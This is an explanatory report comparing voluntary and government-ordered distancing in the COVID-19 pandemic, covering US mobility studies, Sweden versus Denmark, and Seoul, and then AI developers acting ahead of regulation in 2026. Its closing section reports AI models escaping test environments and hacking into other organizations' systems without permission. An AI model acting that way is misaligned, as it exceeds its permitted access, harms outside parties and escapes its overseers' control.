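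Phone-location data do not show whose decision kept a person at home, which is their main limitation for determining who acted first. The data look the same for an engineer whom Microsoft had sent home, a parent whose child's school had closed, a waiter who had lost a job, and a retiree afraid of infection.

### Dating the change

A structural break is the date at which a series departs from its earlier trend. Cronin and Evans looked for breaks with a method from macroeconomics. They picked a possible date $c$, then fitted one curve to the daily figures before it and another to the figures from that date on:

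$$y_t = \begin{cases} f_1(t) + w_1(t) + \varepsilon_t & \text{if } t < c \\ f_2(t) + w_2(t) + \varepsilon_t & \text{if } t \ge c \end{cases}$$

Here $y_t$ is the measure on day $t$, such as the logarithm of visits to restaurants. Each $f$ is a smooth cubic curve, each $w$ is a weekly pattern, since restaurants are busier on Saturdays than on Mondays, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever remains. Cronin and Evans repeated this for every date from February 15 to April 15, each time calculating an F statistic, which measures how much better two separate curves fit than a single curve. The break is the date with the highest F statistic.

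Trying 61 dates makes a good fit by chance more likely, so the F statistic has to be higher than in an ordinary test, and the threshold here was about 24. The lowest value for any national series was 358, and the value for the share of phones at home all day was 9,118, so there is little doubt that behavior changed abruptly.

| Series | National break | When most states broke |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to entertainment | March 8 | 30 on March 7–8 |
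| Phones at home all day | March 10 | 45 on March 10–12 |
| Visits to restaurants | March 12 | 49 on March 8–13 |
| Visits to hotels | March 13 | 24 on March 7–8, 20 on March 13–14 |
| Visits to nonessential shops | March 13 | 32 on March 13–14 |
| Visits to business services | March 13 | 48 on March 13–14 |
| Visits to essential shops | March 14 | 44 on March 13–14 |

All seven national breaks came between March 8 and March 14, before the first stay-at-home orders. People generally gave up entertainment before they cut back on groceries, which makes sense if they were weighing the risk of each trip against their need for it. The state counts include the District of Columbia.

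Business services are mostly office jobs, in fields such as finance and information. Visits to these workplaces broke from their earlier trend on March 13 in 40 states, nine days after Microsoft and Amazon sent their Seattle staff home. Those two companies acted well before the average American office, and these dates show no sign that most other employers copied them immediately.

The exact dates may be off, because the method always produces a single date, even if behavior changed over a week, and Cronin and Evans give no margin of error for it. Hotels are the clearest example. The method dates the change in travelers' plans to one weekend in 24 states and to five or six days later in 20 others, with almost no states in between. It is hard to think of a reason for such a split, so the method probably marked the beginning of the same decline in some states and the end of it in others.

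This uncertainty matters for March 11, the day of the WHO's pandemic statement, President Trump's address and the NBA's suspension. In 32 states, the share of phones at home broke from its earlier pattern on March 10 or 11. The president and the league made their announcements after 9 p.m. Eastern time, too late to keep anyone home that day, so if those dates are exact, neither announcement started the change in those states. But an error of a day or two would reverse that conclusion. Comparing states does not help separate the effects of the three events, because the whole country heard about all of them within hours.

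### Dividing the decline

Binding orders arrived while visits were still falling, so the date of the break does not show how much of the total decline the orders caused. Counties came under school closures, restaurant bans and stay-at-home orders on different days, and Cronin and Evans used these differences to estimate the orders' effect. They measured how visits in a county changed in the days after each order, relative to the county's usual level and to the national change on the same day. They also adjusted for the time since the county's first case and first death. They then calculated how far visits would have fallen by the 25th day after the emergency declaration if governments had done nothing.

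| Measure | Total change | Stay-at-home orders | Other binding orders | Emergency declarations | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonessential shops | −60% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 58% |
| Entertainment | −70% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 73% |
| Hotels | −75% | 3% | 14% | 16% | 67% |
| Restaurants | −65% | 7% | 12% | 9% | 72% |
| Business services | −60% | 13% | 9% | 12% | 66% |
| Essential shops | −34% | 26% | 23% | 28% | 23% |
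| Phones at home all day | +17 points | 23% | 50% | 16% | 11% |

The four columns on the right give each cause's share of the total change, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding. Cronin and Evans call the sum of the last two columns the private response. By that definition, private behavior explains 74% to 83% of the fall in visits to discretionary businesses, which include everything in the table except essential shops. The claim that distancing was mostly voluntary is based on these figures.

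The last row shows the opposite pattern. Binding orders explain about 73% of the rise in the share of phones that stayed home all day, and school closures alone explain 27%. This is probably because staying home all day is harder than giving up restaurants. Most people can stop eating out on their own, but staying in all day is nearly impossible for a parent who has to take a child to school, or for anyone expected at a workplace that is still open. Private caution was enough to empty hotels and theaters, but many of the other reasons for going out remained until governments issued orders.

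The shares depend on what else the model includes. Weighted by population, the average county recorded its first death only three days after its stay-at-home order, and that first death had a larger effect on mobility than most of the orders did. When Cronin and Evans left out the time since the first case and death, the estimated effect of stay-at-home orders rose by 60% on average. A study that omits local deaths will therefore tend to attribute some of the effect of fear to the order.

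### Two sides of a river

To address the same problem, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting zone, a group of counties within which people live and work, where some businesses were under a stay-at-home order and others were not. They tracked customer visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries from March 1 to May 16, and collected the dates of state and county orders. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the week of April 12.

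One example is the Quad Cities, on the Mississippi River. Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, but Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, were not. People on both sides faced much the same epidemic and news, so if visits fell further in Moline than in Davenport, the order is a likely reason.

The comparison takes the form

$$\ln(\text{visits}_{it}) = \beta\,\text{order}_{ct} + \delta\,\text{deaths}_{ct} + \alpha_i + \lambda_{zt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

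Here $\text{visits}_{it}$ is the average number of daily visits to business $i$ in week $t$, and $\text{order}_{ct}$ is 1 if its county $c$ was under a stay-at-home order and 0 otherwise. $\text{deaths}_{ct}$ is roughly the logarithm of the county's deaths so far, and $\alpha_i$ is the business's usual level of visits. The important term is $\lambda_{zt}$, which accounts for anything that affected the whole commuting zone $z$ that week, including a general fear of infection. Goolsbee and Syverson estimated $\beta$, the effect of the order, at −0.076, or about 7% fewer visits.

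The total fall in visits was about 0.9 on the same logarithmic scale. Suppose that two similar shops, one in Moline and one in Davenport, each had 100 visits a day before the epidemic, and that the national estimates apply to both. With the order, the Moline shop is left with

$$100 \times e^{-0.90} \approx 41$$

visits. The Davenport shop, which avoids the order's effect of about 0.07, is left with

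$$100 \times e^{-0.83} \approx 44$$

The order accounted for about three of the 59 visits the Moline shop lost. Goolsbee and Syverson put the order's effect at 7 of 60 percentage points, which is how much it would have reduced visits to a shop that still had all its customers. By either calculation, most of the customers would have stayed away without the order.

Goolsbee and Syverson first ran a simpler regression that compared each business with itself, before and during an order, without the terms for deaths and for the commuting zone. The estimate was −0.714, nearly ten times as large as with those terms, which would mean that orders cut visits by about half. In Moline, the shop had 100 visits before the order and 41 during it. The simpler regression treats that whole decline as the effect of the order, even though visits in Davenport fell to 44 without one. People were already frightened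 when the orders came, so the estimate includes the effect of their fear. Adding county deaths reduces it only to −0.545, because people were also reacting to news from outside their county.

The smaller estimate held up in several checks. It was −0.068 in commuting zones that bordered a place with no order, and −0.080 where the orders differed only in timing. Customers did not rush to the shops in the week before an order or travel farther once it took effect. Lifting an order raised visits by about 5%, roughly the reverse of the effect of imposing one. Visits to the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry and state fell by more than 70%, compared with about 45% for the quietest fifth, which suggests customers were avoiding crowds.

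Goolsbee and Syverson write that "legal restrictions" explain only 7 points of the decline, but their estimate covers only stay-at-home orders. Gupta and colleagues note that even the states without such an order closed restaurants and restricted some other businesses. Davenport's 44 visits therefore reflect Iowa's own restrictions as well as the epidemic, and the 7 points measure only what a stay-at-home order added. Illinois's order may also have alarmed people in Iowa, which would make the difference between the two towns smaller than the order's full effect.

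Orders aimed at particular businesses had much larger effects. Goolsbee and Syverson estimate that restrictions on restaurants and bars reduced visits to them by almost 30% and raised visits to grocers and other food shops by 27%. Much of this was a shift from one kind of business to another, so it had little effect on total visits.

Using other phone data, Xiong and colleagues at the University of Maryland also found small effects. They estimated that stay-at-home orders reduced trips and distance traveled by just under 5%. States that threatened fines and possible jail reduced trips by a percentage point or two more than states that did not specify a penalty. *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders* reports that the share of District of Columbia residents staying home rose from 27% to 54% within two weeks in mid-March, before the District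 issued its stay-at-home order.

According to *Human mobility trends during the early stage of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the share of people staying home rose by 4.3 percentage points on average between the week before a stay-at-home order and the week after. The change varied widely between states, with a rise of 13 points in New Jersey and a slight fall in South Carolina. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, so New Jersey's worsening epidemic probably explains some of its increase.

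### Emergency declarations as warnings

Gupta, Simon and Wing compared mobility across states. One of their measures was a mixing index from the company PlaceIQ, which estimates how many other phones a phone is likely to encounter. The index fell by 73% between March 1 and April 14, while the typical time spent at home rose by 61%. In most states that issued a stay-at-home order, mobility had already fallen sharply before the order, and it fell almost as much in states that never issued one.

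Among government actions, emergency declarations had the clearest effect on the mixing index, although they restricted almost no one. Gupta and colleagues estimated that declarations had reduced the index by about 52% after 20 days. The index fell from 194 to 52 between the first week of March and the second week of April. They calculated from their model that it would have fallen only to 145 without the declarations, so the declarations account for about 65% of the decline.

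Cronin and Evans estimated that declarations explain much less of the change, between 7% and 28% depending on the measure. The mixing index is a different outcome, but the methods also differ. Gupta and colleagues estimated the effect of each kind of event separately, and most states had also closed schools and restaurants within 20 days of a declaration, so some of the effect they attribute to declarations may come from those closures. Cronin and Evans included the other orders in the same model, so their lower range is probably the better guide.

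Even the lower range is uncertain, because most states declared emergencies too close together for their timing to reveal much. Governors may also have declared emergencies sooner where residents were already worried. But the declarations plausibly changed behavior, because residents had reason to think a governor would declare an emergency only if the threat was serious. Gupta and colleagues treat the declarations mainly as information, but caution that people may have reacted to whichever measure came first.

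If so, much of the "private" response was a response to government. Removing emergency declarations from Cronin and Evans's private share lowers it from 74% to 58% for nonessential shops and from 27% to 11% for staying home all day. For restaurants and entertainment, the share stays above 70%.

### What counts as voluntary

A voluntary response is a change in behavior that no binding order required, even if official advice prompted it. By that definition, someone who stayed home because the governor had declared an emergency acted voluntarily. But that person was responding to the government, whereas Twitter acted ahead of it by sending staff home before officials advised doing so.

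Federal advice raises the same difficulty. On March 16 the White House asked Americans to avoid restaurants, bars and gatherings of more than ten people. Because the advice applied everywhere on the same day, comparing counties cannot reveal its effect. Cronin and Evans's model includes any such effect in the national change for that date, which they count as private. The advice cannot explain the breaks, which came two to eight days earlier, but it may explain some of the decline that followed.

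The private share also includes closures by businesses. Macy's and Nordstrom closed all their stores on March 17, and the country's largest mall operator closed its malls the next day. Cronin and Evans reasonably cite these closures as evidence that companies acted before most states did. But shoppers who stayed away because a store was closed did not choose to. Phone data cannot show how much of the private response came from organizations and how much from individuals, so they do not establish that employers and retailers led the public, since customers may have stopped coming before the stores closed.

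Stay-at-home orders explicitly allowed people to buy food and medicine, yet binding orders explain about half of the fall in visits to essential shops. Cronin and Evans suggest that the orders also worked as warnings, leading some people to skip trips they were still allowed to make.

Orders may also have displaced voluntary action. As deaths rose in late March, more people would have decided to stay home without being told to, but once an order was in force, they would appear in the data as complying with it. The order's measured effect would therefore overstate how much it changed their behavior. Without the order, there might also have been more infections, which would have frightened others into staying home.

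Voluntary caution did not last. Gupta and colleagues found that mobility began to recover before most states officially reopened. The mixing index more than doubled between late April and mid-June. Reopening policies explain almost none of that increase, but about 31% of the rise in the share of people leaving home. A stay-at-home order that had little effect when it began might still have slowed the recovery in mobility, and a comparison of the weeks just before and after it began would miss that effect.

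### Studies that find larger effects

The strongest case that orders mattered comes from data on jobs and spending. For *The cost of the COVID-19 crisis* (journal version 2025), Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber surveyed more than 10,000 people in January and April 2020. They estimated that living in a county under lockdown made a person 2.8 percentage points less likely to be employed, and that lockdowns accounted for close to 60% of the national fall in employment. Households under lockdown also spent about 27% less than others.

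Governments were more likely to impose lockdowns where the virus seemed worse, so directly comparing places with and without lockdowns would have mixed the effects of lockdowns with those of the virus. Coibion and colleagues therefore used whether a county had any confirmed case as an instrument, a variable that should affect jobs and spending only by making a lockdown more likely. They argue that most lockdowns began when a place had only a handful of cases, that chance largely decided where those cases appeared, and that so few cases would not have changed people's behavior by themselves.

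The last part of the argument has some support, since Gupta and colleagues found little change in mobility after a state's first confirmed case. The claim about chance is harder to accept. By the end of March, 93% of Americans lived in a county with a case. The other counties were probably mostly rural, so their residents may have kept their jobs for reasons unrelated to lockdowns.

The results need not contradict Goolsbee and Syverson's, because visits can fall without a matching fall in jobs. A restaurant with 44 customers instead of 100 may keep its cook, but it may lay the cook off if it is ordered to close the dining room. Other evidence on employment is mixed. Goolsbee and Syverson mention a study that attributes 60% of the job losses to state policies, although its evidence did not rule out that the losses had begun earlier. In their review of the research, Gupta and colleagues report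 that state policies raised claims for unemployment insurance by only 2% to 8%.

Some mobility studies also attribute more of the decline in movement to government orders. In *Early social distancing policies in Europe, changes in mobility*, which covers 27 countries, mandatory stay-at-home orders were associated with 16.7% less mobility, and official advice to stay home with 8.4% less. The margins of error overlap, but the estimates suggest that advice may achieve about half as much as an order. In the state of Georgia, mobility fell by 19% in the ten days after the first distancing orders, according to *The interplay of policy, behavior, and socioeconomic conditions in early COVID-19 epidemiology*. The later shelter-in-place order had no lasting further effect. Studies that look only at stay-at-home orders may therefore be measuring the government action that had the least effect, because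 it came last.

In *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*, Yang, Gaulin and colleagues (2025) conclude that lockdowns and voluntary distancing were both important, though they agree that much of the fall in mobility came before state lockdowns. For each state, they tried to predict mobility from reported cases, deaths and whether a lockdown was in force. The typical model explained about 71% of the variation in mobility, but only 46% when lockdowns were left out. This is weak evidence about lockdowns because, as in the simple regression for Moline, lockdowns were in force during the weeks when people everywhere were staying home.

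The paper's more useful idea is that voluntary distancing depends on whether people believe the official figures. As reported cases rose, mobility fell more steeply in Massachusetts than in West Virginia. In the paper's simulations, the country would have had over 240,000 more deaths before June 2020 if every state had responded as West Virginia did, and about 24,000 fewer if every state had responded as Massachusetts did. These numbers depend heavily on the model, but the asymmetry is plausible. If this is right, even people who acted before any order relied on governments for credible information.

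### Who could stay home

*Observed Mobility Behavior Data Reveal "Social Distancing Inertia"* (Ghader, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) counted people as staying home if they made no trip longer than a mile. It found that the share of Americans staying home rose quickly from 20% to 35%, then stopped rising for three weeks, although cases kept increasing and more states issued orders. Trips to work fell by only about half.

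Ghader and colleagues call the plateau inertia and suggest that many people were reluctant to change their habits, though they acknowledge that some of the remaining trips may have been essential. Jobs are probably a large part of the explanation. In April, 54% of people in the District of Columbia were staying home, compared with about 27% in Mississippi and South Carolina. The District has unusually many office jobs, though its residents may also have been more worried about the virus.

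Studies at several geographic scales have found that people of higher socioeconomic status were more likely to distance themselves, according to *U.S. regional differences in physical distancing*. The pattern within King County was similar. Differences in mobility are not a reliable measure of how seriously people took the danger, because a warehouse worker might have been as afraid as a software engineer but, unlike the engineer, unable to work from home.

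Other people stayed home because they had lost their jobs. The unemployment rate rose from 4.4% in March to 14.7% in April. Employment fell most steeply among Hispanic workers, people aged 20 to 24, and those with a high school degree or some college. Gupta and colleagues report that much of the difference in unemployment between groups came from the jobs people already had, particularly whether they could do them remotely or worked in an essential industry. Those who kept their jobs saw little change in hours or earnings. In Coibion and colleagues' survey, however, 42% of employed respondents said they had lost earnings because of the virus, with an average loss of more than $5,000.

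Customers' caution put some of the people staying home out of work. Visits to theaters had almost disappeared by the week of April 12. A theater employee at home without pay that week would count toward the rise in distancing just as a salaried Microsoft employee would. Supermarkets still had roughly half their usual visits and needed staff. Stay-at-home orders exempted essential work, so a cashier had to go in whether or not the state had issued an order.

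## Sweden and Seoul, where distancing came without a lockdown

Sweden is a better test than the United States of how much voluntary caution achieves by itself, because most of the American states that never issued a stay-at-home order still closed restaurants and restricted some other businesses. Sweden kept restaurants, shops and schools for younger children open in the spring of 2020, and Swedes still cut their spending almost as much as people in Denmark, which had a lockdown. But Sweden had far more deaths per person in the first wave than its neighbors. Seoul had no lockdown either and recorded only two deaths by late April, but South Korea was also testing people and tracing their contacts, which Sweden barely did that spring.

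### What Sweden ordered and what it advised

Sweden relied mostly on official advice, but it did issue a few binding orders.

| Date in 2020 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Stay home if feeling unwell | Advice |
| March 12 | No public gatherings of more than 500 people | Binding |
| March 16 | Employers should let staff work from home; people over 70 should limit close contact | Advice |
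| March 17 | Upper secondary schools and universities should teach remotely | Advice |
| March 24 | Avoid meeting friends and relatives in person, if possible | Advice |
| March 25 | Table service only, and no crowding, in restaurants, cafés and bars | Binding |
| March 29 | No public gatherings of more than 50 people | Binding |
| April 1 | No visits to care homes for older people | Binding |

Most of these dates come from *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (Andersen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) and *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021), an interim report by Sweden's Corona Commission. The restaurant rule's starting date comes from an official notice on Krisinformation.se, *Ban on crowding in restaurants, cafés and bars*. Sweden also joined other EU countries in restricting entry from abroad.

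Sweden's first limit on gatherings banned those of more than 500 people, and it took effect on the day New York State set the same limit. Swedish organizers who broke it risked a fine or up to six months in jail, according to INGSA's *Public gatherings larger than 500 people banned*. New York later closed restaurant dining rooms and ordered people to stay home, but Sweden did neither.

Sweden avoided a lockdown partly because its constitution does not let the government declare a state of emergency in peacetime. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* (2021), a comparison of official documents by Seing, Stefánsdóttir and colleagues, also points to the independence of Swedish public agencies. The Public Health Agency issued most of the country's measures, while in Denmark the government and parliament took the lead and sometimes went further than their own health experts recommended.

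Phone records show that Swedes began moving around less before the agency called on them to work from home and avoid unnecessary travel, according to the Corona Commission. They therefore acted before some of the official advice, and without an order. They may not have been ahead of neighboring governments, however. Denmark and Norway announced strict measures on March 11 and 12, and Swedes could see how seriously their neighbors took the danger.

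### Spending in Sweden and Denmark

Andersen and colleagues used the different policies of Denmark and Sweden as a natural experiment. Cases began rising quickly in both countries in the last week of February, mostly among people returning from the Alps and northern Italy. On March 11 Denmark's prime minister announced that schools, universities and nonessential public offices would close. A week later the government banned gatherings of more than ten people, closed malls and hairdressers, and limited restaurants to takeaway.

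The economists had the transactions of about 760,000 Danish and 100,000 Swedish customers of Danske Bank, including card payments, cash withdrawals and online invoices. For each person $i$ in country $c$ on day $t$, they calculated

$$\text{excess}_{ict} = \frac{s_{ict} - s_{ic,t-364}}{\bar{s}_c}$$

Here $s$ is the person's spending and $\bar{s}_c$ is the country's average daily spending per person in 2019. Going back 364 days instead of 365 compares each day with the same day of the week. They then subtracted the average for January 2 to February 15 from the average for March 11 to April 5, and weighted the Swedish customers to match the Danish ones in age, sex and income.

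Danish spending went from 2.9% above the previous year's level to 25.9% below it, a fall of 28.7 percentage points. Swedish spending went from 1.3% above to 23.5% below, a fall of 24.8 points. The difference of 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, is the estimated effect of the Danish lockdown. If Danish spending would otherwise have fallen as much as Swedish spending did, about 86% of the Danish fall would have happened without the lockdown.

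Sweden seems to be a fairly good guide to what would have happened in Denmark without a lockdown. Stock prices followed almost the same path in the two countries, unemployment claims rose only slightly more sharply in Denmark, and both governments paid much of the wages of workers sent home. But the Swedish fall was not entirely voluntary, because it includes the effects of limits on gatherings and of any shops that closed by choice. It may also include a reaction to Denmark's lockdown.

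The result resembles the American estimates, in which stay-at-home orders account for a small part of the fall in visits to businesses. It is weaker evidence about a lockdown's effect on infection. Restaurants, entertainment, hairdressers and dentists made up only about 11% of spending in the Danish sample before the pandemic, so closing most of them could not reduce total spending by much. They are also places where people sit close together indoors or touch one another, so a lockdown could have a small effect on spending and a much larger one on the spread of the virus.

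The averages also hide a difference between age groups. Among people aged 18 to 29, spending fell about 10 points more in Denmark than in Sweden. Among those over 70, it fell about 5 points *less* in Denmark, even though the government had closed many of the places where they could spend money. Andersen and colleagues attribute this to the risk of infection. In their view, young Swedes had little to fear for themselves and kept going out, while older Danes felt safer because the lockdown had reduced the amount of virus around them.

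The explanation for the young is convincing, but the one for the old is less certain. Deaths in the two countries did not diverge until about two weeks after the Danish lockdown began, more than halfway through the study period, so older Danes had little time to notice that they were safer. Sweden had also singled out people over 70 on March 16 and advised them on April 1 to avoid shopping. Some of the difference may come from older Swedes following that advice.

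ProMarket's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020), an August summary of the research for a general audience, put excess deaths since the pandemic began at 5,500 in Sweden and 200 in Denmark. Sweden has nearly twice as many people, so its excess deaths per person were about 15 times Denmark's, even though consumers in the two countries had cut back by similar amounts.

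### What a lockdown might have changed

Denmark is only one country, and it may have been lucky. In *The lockdown effect*, Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) instead compared Sweden with a synthetic control, a weighted average of several countries that locked down. They chose the weights so that the average resembled Sweden as closely as possible before the lockdowns, then used what happened to it afterward to estimate what a lockdown would have done in Sweden.

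They started with 13 western European countries. For each one they counted days from the first on which confirmed infections passed one per million residents, and used the 13 days after that, before any of the countries had locked down. The weights $w$ solve

$$\min_{w}\ (x_1 - X_0 w)'\,V\,(x_1 - X_0 w), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

The list $x_1$ contains 16 facts about Sweden: the logarithm of infections on each of the 13 days, the population, the share of people over 65 and the share living in cities. $X_0$ contains the same facts for the other countries, and $V$ sets the weight given to each fact. The best match for Sweden was a mix of 30.0% Denmark, 25.8% the Netherlands, 25.3% Finland, 15.0% Norway and 3.9% Spain.

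Sweden recorded about 5,800 COVID-19 deaths between mid-March and September 1, while the mixture had about 3,000. The comparison suggests that a nine-week lockdown from March 15 would have reduced deaths by 48% and confirmed infections by 75%. Because infection counts depend on testing, Born and colleagues repeated the analysis, matching early deaths instead. The new mixture was very different, with Belgium making up more than half of it, and suggested that a lockdown would have reduced deaths by 38%, or about 2,200 people. They use this lower figure in their main conclusion.

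When they left out one country at a time, the estimated reduction in deaths ranged from 26%, without the Netherlands, to 82%, without Finland. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. They also treated each of the other countries in turn as the one without a lockdown, and none differed from its own mixture nearly as much as Sweden did. *The unseen toll*, a later study of excess deaths, found about 30 more per 100,000 residents in Sweden than in its synthetic version, or roughly 3,100 additional deaths.

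"Lockdown" has a broad meaning here. Of the five countries in the first mixture, only Spain, with less than 4% of the weight, had a stay-at-home order, according to the study's list of measures. The others mainly closed shops, restaurants or public offices and banned small gatherings. The estimate therefore suggests that the closures that usually came before stay-at-home orders saved lives, which does not conflict with the American finding that the orders themselves added little.

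Born and colleagues found that Sweden and the mixture did not diverge until three or four weeks into the lockdown, and they suggest that voluntary caution explains some of the delay. Google's phone data show that Swedes began traveling less and staying home more before the lockdown date, following the same pattern as the other countries but to a smaller extent. But in *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo (2022) found sizable effects within one week. They attribute the longer delay mainly to how little Sweden was testing. If they are right, the delay is poor evidence that caution was working.

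Both kinds of comparison could exaggerate the effect of policy if Sweden had more undetected infections than its neighbors when they locked down. The Commission thinks the virus was probably spreading considerably faster in March than the official data showed. Regions such as Stockholm, where schools had their winter break in the last week of February, later had noticeably more excess deaths than regions with breaks in other weeks, probably because families brought the virus back from the Alps. Matching on confirmed cases would not account for much of this early spread.

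Born and colleagues estimate that a lockdown would have lowered Sweden's annual growth rate by 1.6 percentage points in the first quarter of 2020 and 0.7 in the second, when growth had already fallen by 9 points. These effects are small partly because Sweden's trading partners had locked down anyway. The estimate also leaves out the social and psychological harms of a lockdown, which defenders of the Swedish approach tend to stress.

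### The Commission's verdict

Sweden's government set up the Corona Commission under pressure from parliament, and its eight members included professors of economics and political science (Ahlander and Pollard, 2022). In its final report, the Corona Commission (2022) called the reliance on voluntary advice "fundamentally correct" because it left people with more of their personal freedom than in many other countries. It also concluded that the measures were too few and too late. The Commission said Sweden should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centers, hairdressers, swimming pools and similar indoor places in mid-March, and asked people returning from winter holidays to stay home for at least seven days.

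Supporters and critics of the Swedish approach can both quote this report, but it consistently favours short closures at the start, to buy time, and mostly advice after that. The Commission compared this to fire services sending a large crew first and standing some of it down later. It was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary, partly because many countries that used them had worse outcomes than Sweden. This argument is weak on its own, because countries with severe epidemics had more reason to lock down. Synthetic controls are meant to address that problem, but Born and colleagues studied only the first wave, so their results do not show that the Commission was wrong about later lockdowns.

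The Commission also criticized the advice. Before Easter the Public Health Agency told people to "think about whether your trip is necessary" instead of telling them to stay home. Working from home was easier for people with office jobs and uncrowded housing. Caution did little for people who could not control their own contacts. *The aftermath of COVID-19* (Burström, Hemström and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90% of those who died were 70 or older, and that half of these lived in nursing homes. Research for the Commission suggests that staff, rather than visiting relatives, brought the virus into the homes.

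### Deaths over three years

Later figures made Sweden look better. Forthun, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated how many more people per 100,000 died than expected from the previous decade's trend, adjusting for age and sex.

| Country | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 75 | 17 | 25 | 117 |
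| Denmark | 1 | 33 | 52 | 86 |
| Norway | 6 | 27 | 88 | 121 |
| Finland | 15 | 45 | 130 | 190 |

Over the whole period, Sweden is indistinguishable from Norway, with 95% ranges of −6 to 240 and 0 to 242. The ranking also depends on the measure. Burström and colleagues used a simpler comparison with 2015–2019 and found that Sweden had the lowest excess mortality of the four, at 4.4%. But it had the most reported COVID-19 deaths per person by the end of 2023, about two and a half times Norway's rate.

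Lindström (2024) objects in *Sweden's excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media* that three-year totals don't show when people died. Some frail Norwegians who survived 2020 probably died in 2022, after Norway lifted its restrictions. Lindström calculates that if Sweden's excess deaths had followed Norway's timing, about 7,000 people would have lived roughly two years longer.

The first column of the table is the most relevant for judging the decisions of March 2020, because the later ones also reflect vaccines, new variants and the end of restrictions. Unusually low mortality in 2019 may explain some of Sweden's high figure for 2020, but Burström and colleagues cite research that found it could explain only a small part of the difference from Denmark. Voluntary caution very probably prevented a much worse first wave in Sweden, but it was not enough to keep deaths near the level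 in neighboring countries.

### Seoul in February

South Korea never imposed a lockdown, and its distancing policies relied heavily on voluntary participation, according to *The Unequal Effects of Social Distancing Policy on Subway Ridership* (Ha, Jo and colleagues, 2022). In *The effect of adaptive mobility policy to the spread of COVID-19*, Yoon, Oh and colleagues (2020) looked for structural breaks in hourly subway, traffic and phone-location data to find when behavior in Seoul changed. They compared each day with the same weekday in 2019.

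In Seoul, the main drop in use of the subway, department stores and well-known restaurants came on Saturday, February 22, the day before the government raised its national alert to level 4. Subway ridership, already down about 15% since early February, settled at about 41% below the previous year. Road traffic fell by only 13%, partly because some people switched from trains to cars, so the subway figures overstate the drop in travel. Confirmed cases in the city did not rise sharply until two weeks later.

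Yoon and colleagues attribute the early change mostly to personal choice, arguing that no single policy could have changed so many kinds of trips overnight. The alert did not cause a change that began a day before it, but one day is a very short lead, and attendance in the main office districts did not drop until Monday, after the alert. The researchers conclude that behavior, policy and the epidemic changed at about the same time, with none clearly leading, and they do not claim to know what prompted people to act. One likely trigger is the news of Friday, February 21, when the country reported 100 new cases in a day for the first time and online searches about the virus jumped. If so, Seoul's residents acted before the alert in response to government figures.

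Seoul had 633 confirmed cases and two deaths by April 28. Caution alone does not explain these low numbers, because most of South Korea's early cases were in and around the city of Daegu, and health officials traced the contacts of every confirmed patient in Seoul and quarantined people who might have been exposed. Sweden's Public Health Agency did not publish its first guidance on building up contact tracing until July 22, after the first wave had ended. Until then, people in Sweden with mild symptoms could stay home, but they usually had no way to find out whether they had COVID-19 or to warn those they might have infected.

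## AI developers, customers and insurers acting ahead of law

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is one of the clearest cases so far of a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, slowing its own work before a government required it to. The effect is probably small, since forecasters who modeled the delay estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Insurers, employers and an academic conference have also acted on warnings about AI, mostly to protect themselves.

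### What governments had asked for

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers came from the states and dealt mostly with disclosure.

| Date | Measure | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Binding | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| September 29, 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Internal controls, an internal check on them, an outside auditor, a board committee |
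| November 30, 2026 | Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" | Proposal to other governments | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Binding | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Start of 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 takes effect | Binding | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

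The details of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company it covers. A developer could apparently meet every requirement in the table without delaying the training of its next model.

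The White House accord is the closest to official advice, although the companies that received the advice also signed it. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. He told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. The accord called for controls and audits but did not ask anyone to slow down. Basu (2026) summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

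Anthropic's delay therefore came before any binding order and went further than official advice, and it is hard to reconcile with the instruction to press ahead. It also came before the British proposal for a compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for the compact on the day of Anthropic's announcement, but the company had already mentioned a training delay to Axios by November 24.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given the slowness of governments as a reason for not waiting for them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

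### The warnings

Frontier developers had plenty of warning by November. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their closed test environments. Some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission. An unreleased OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

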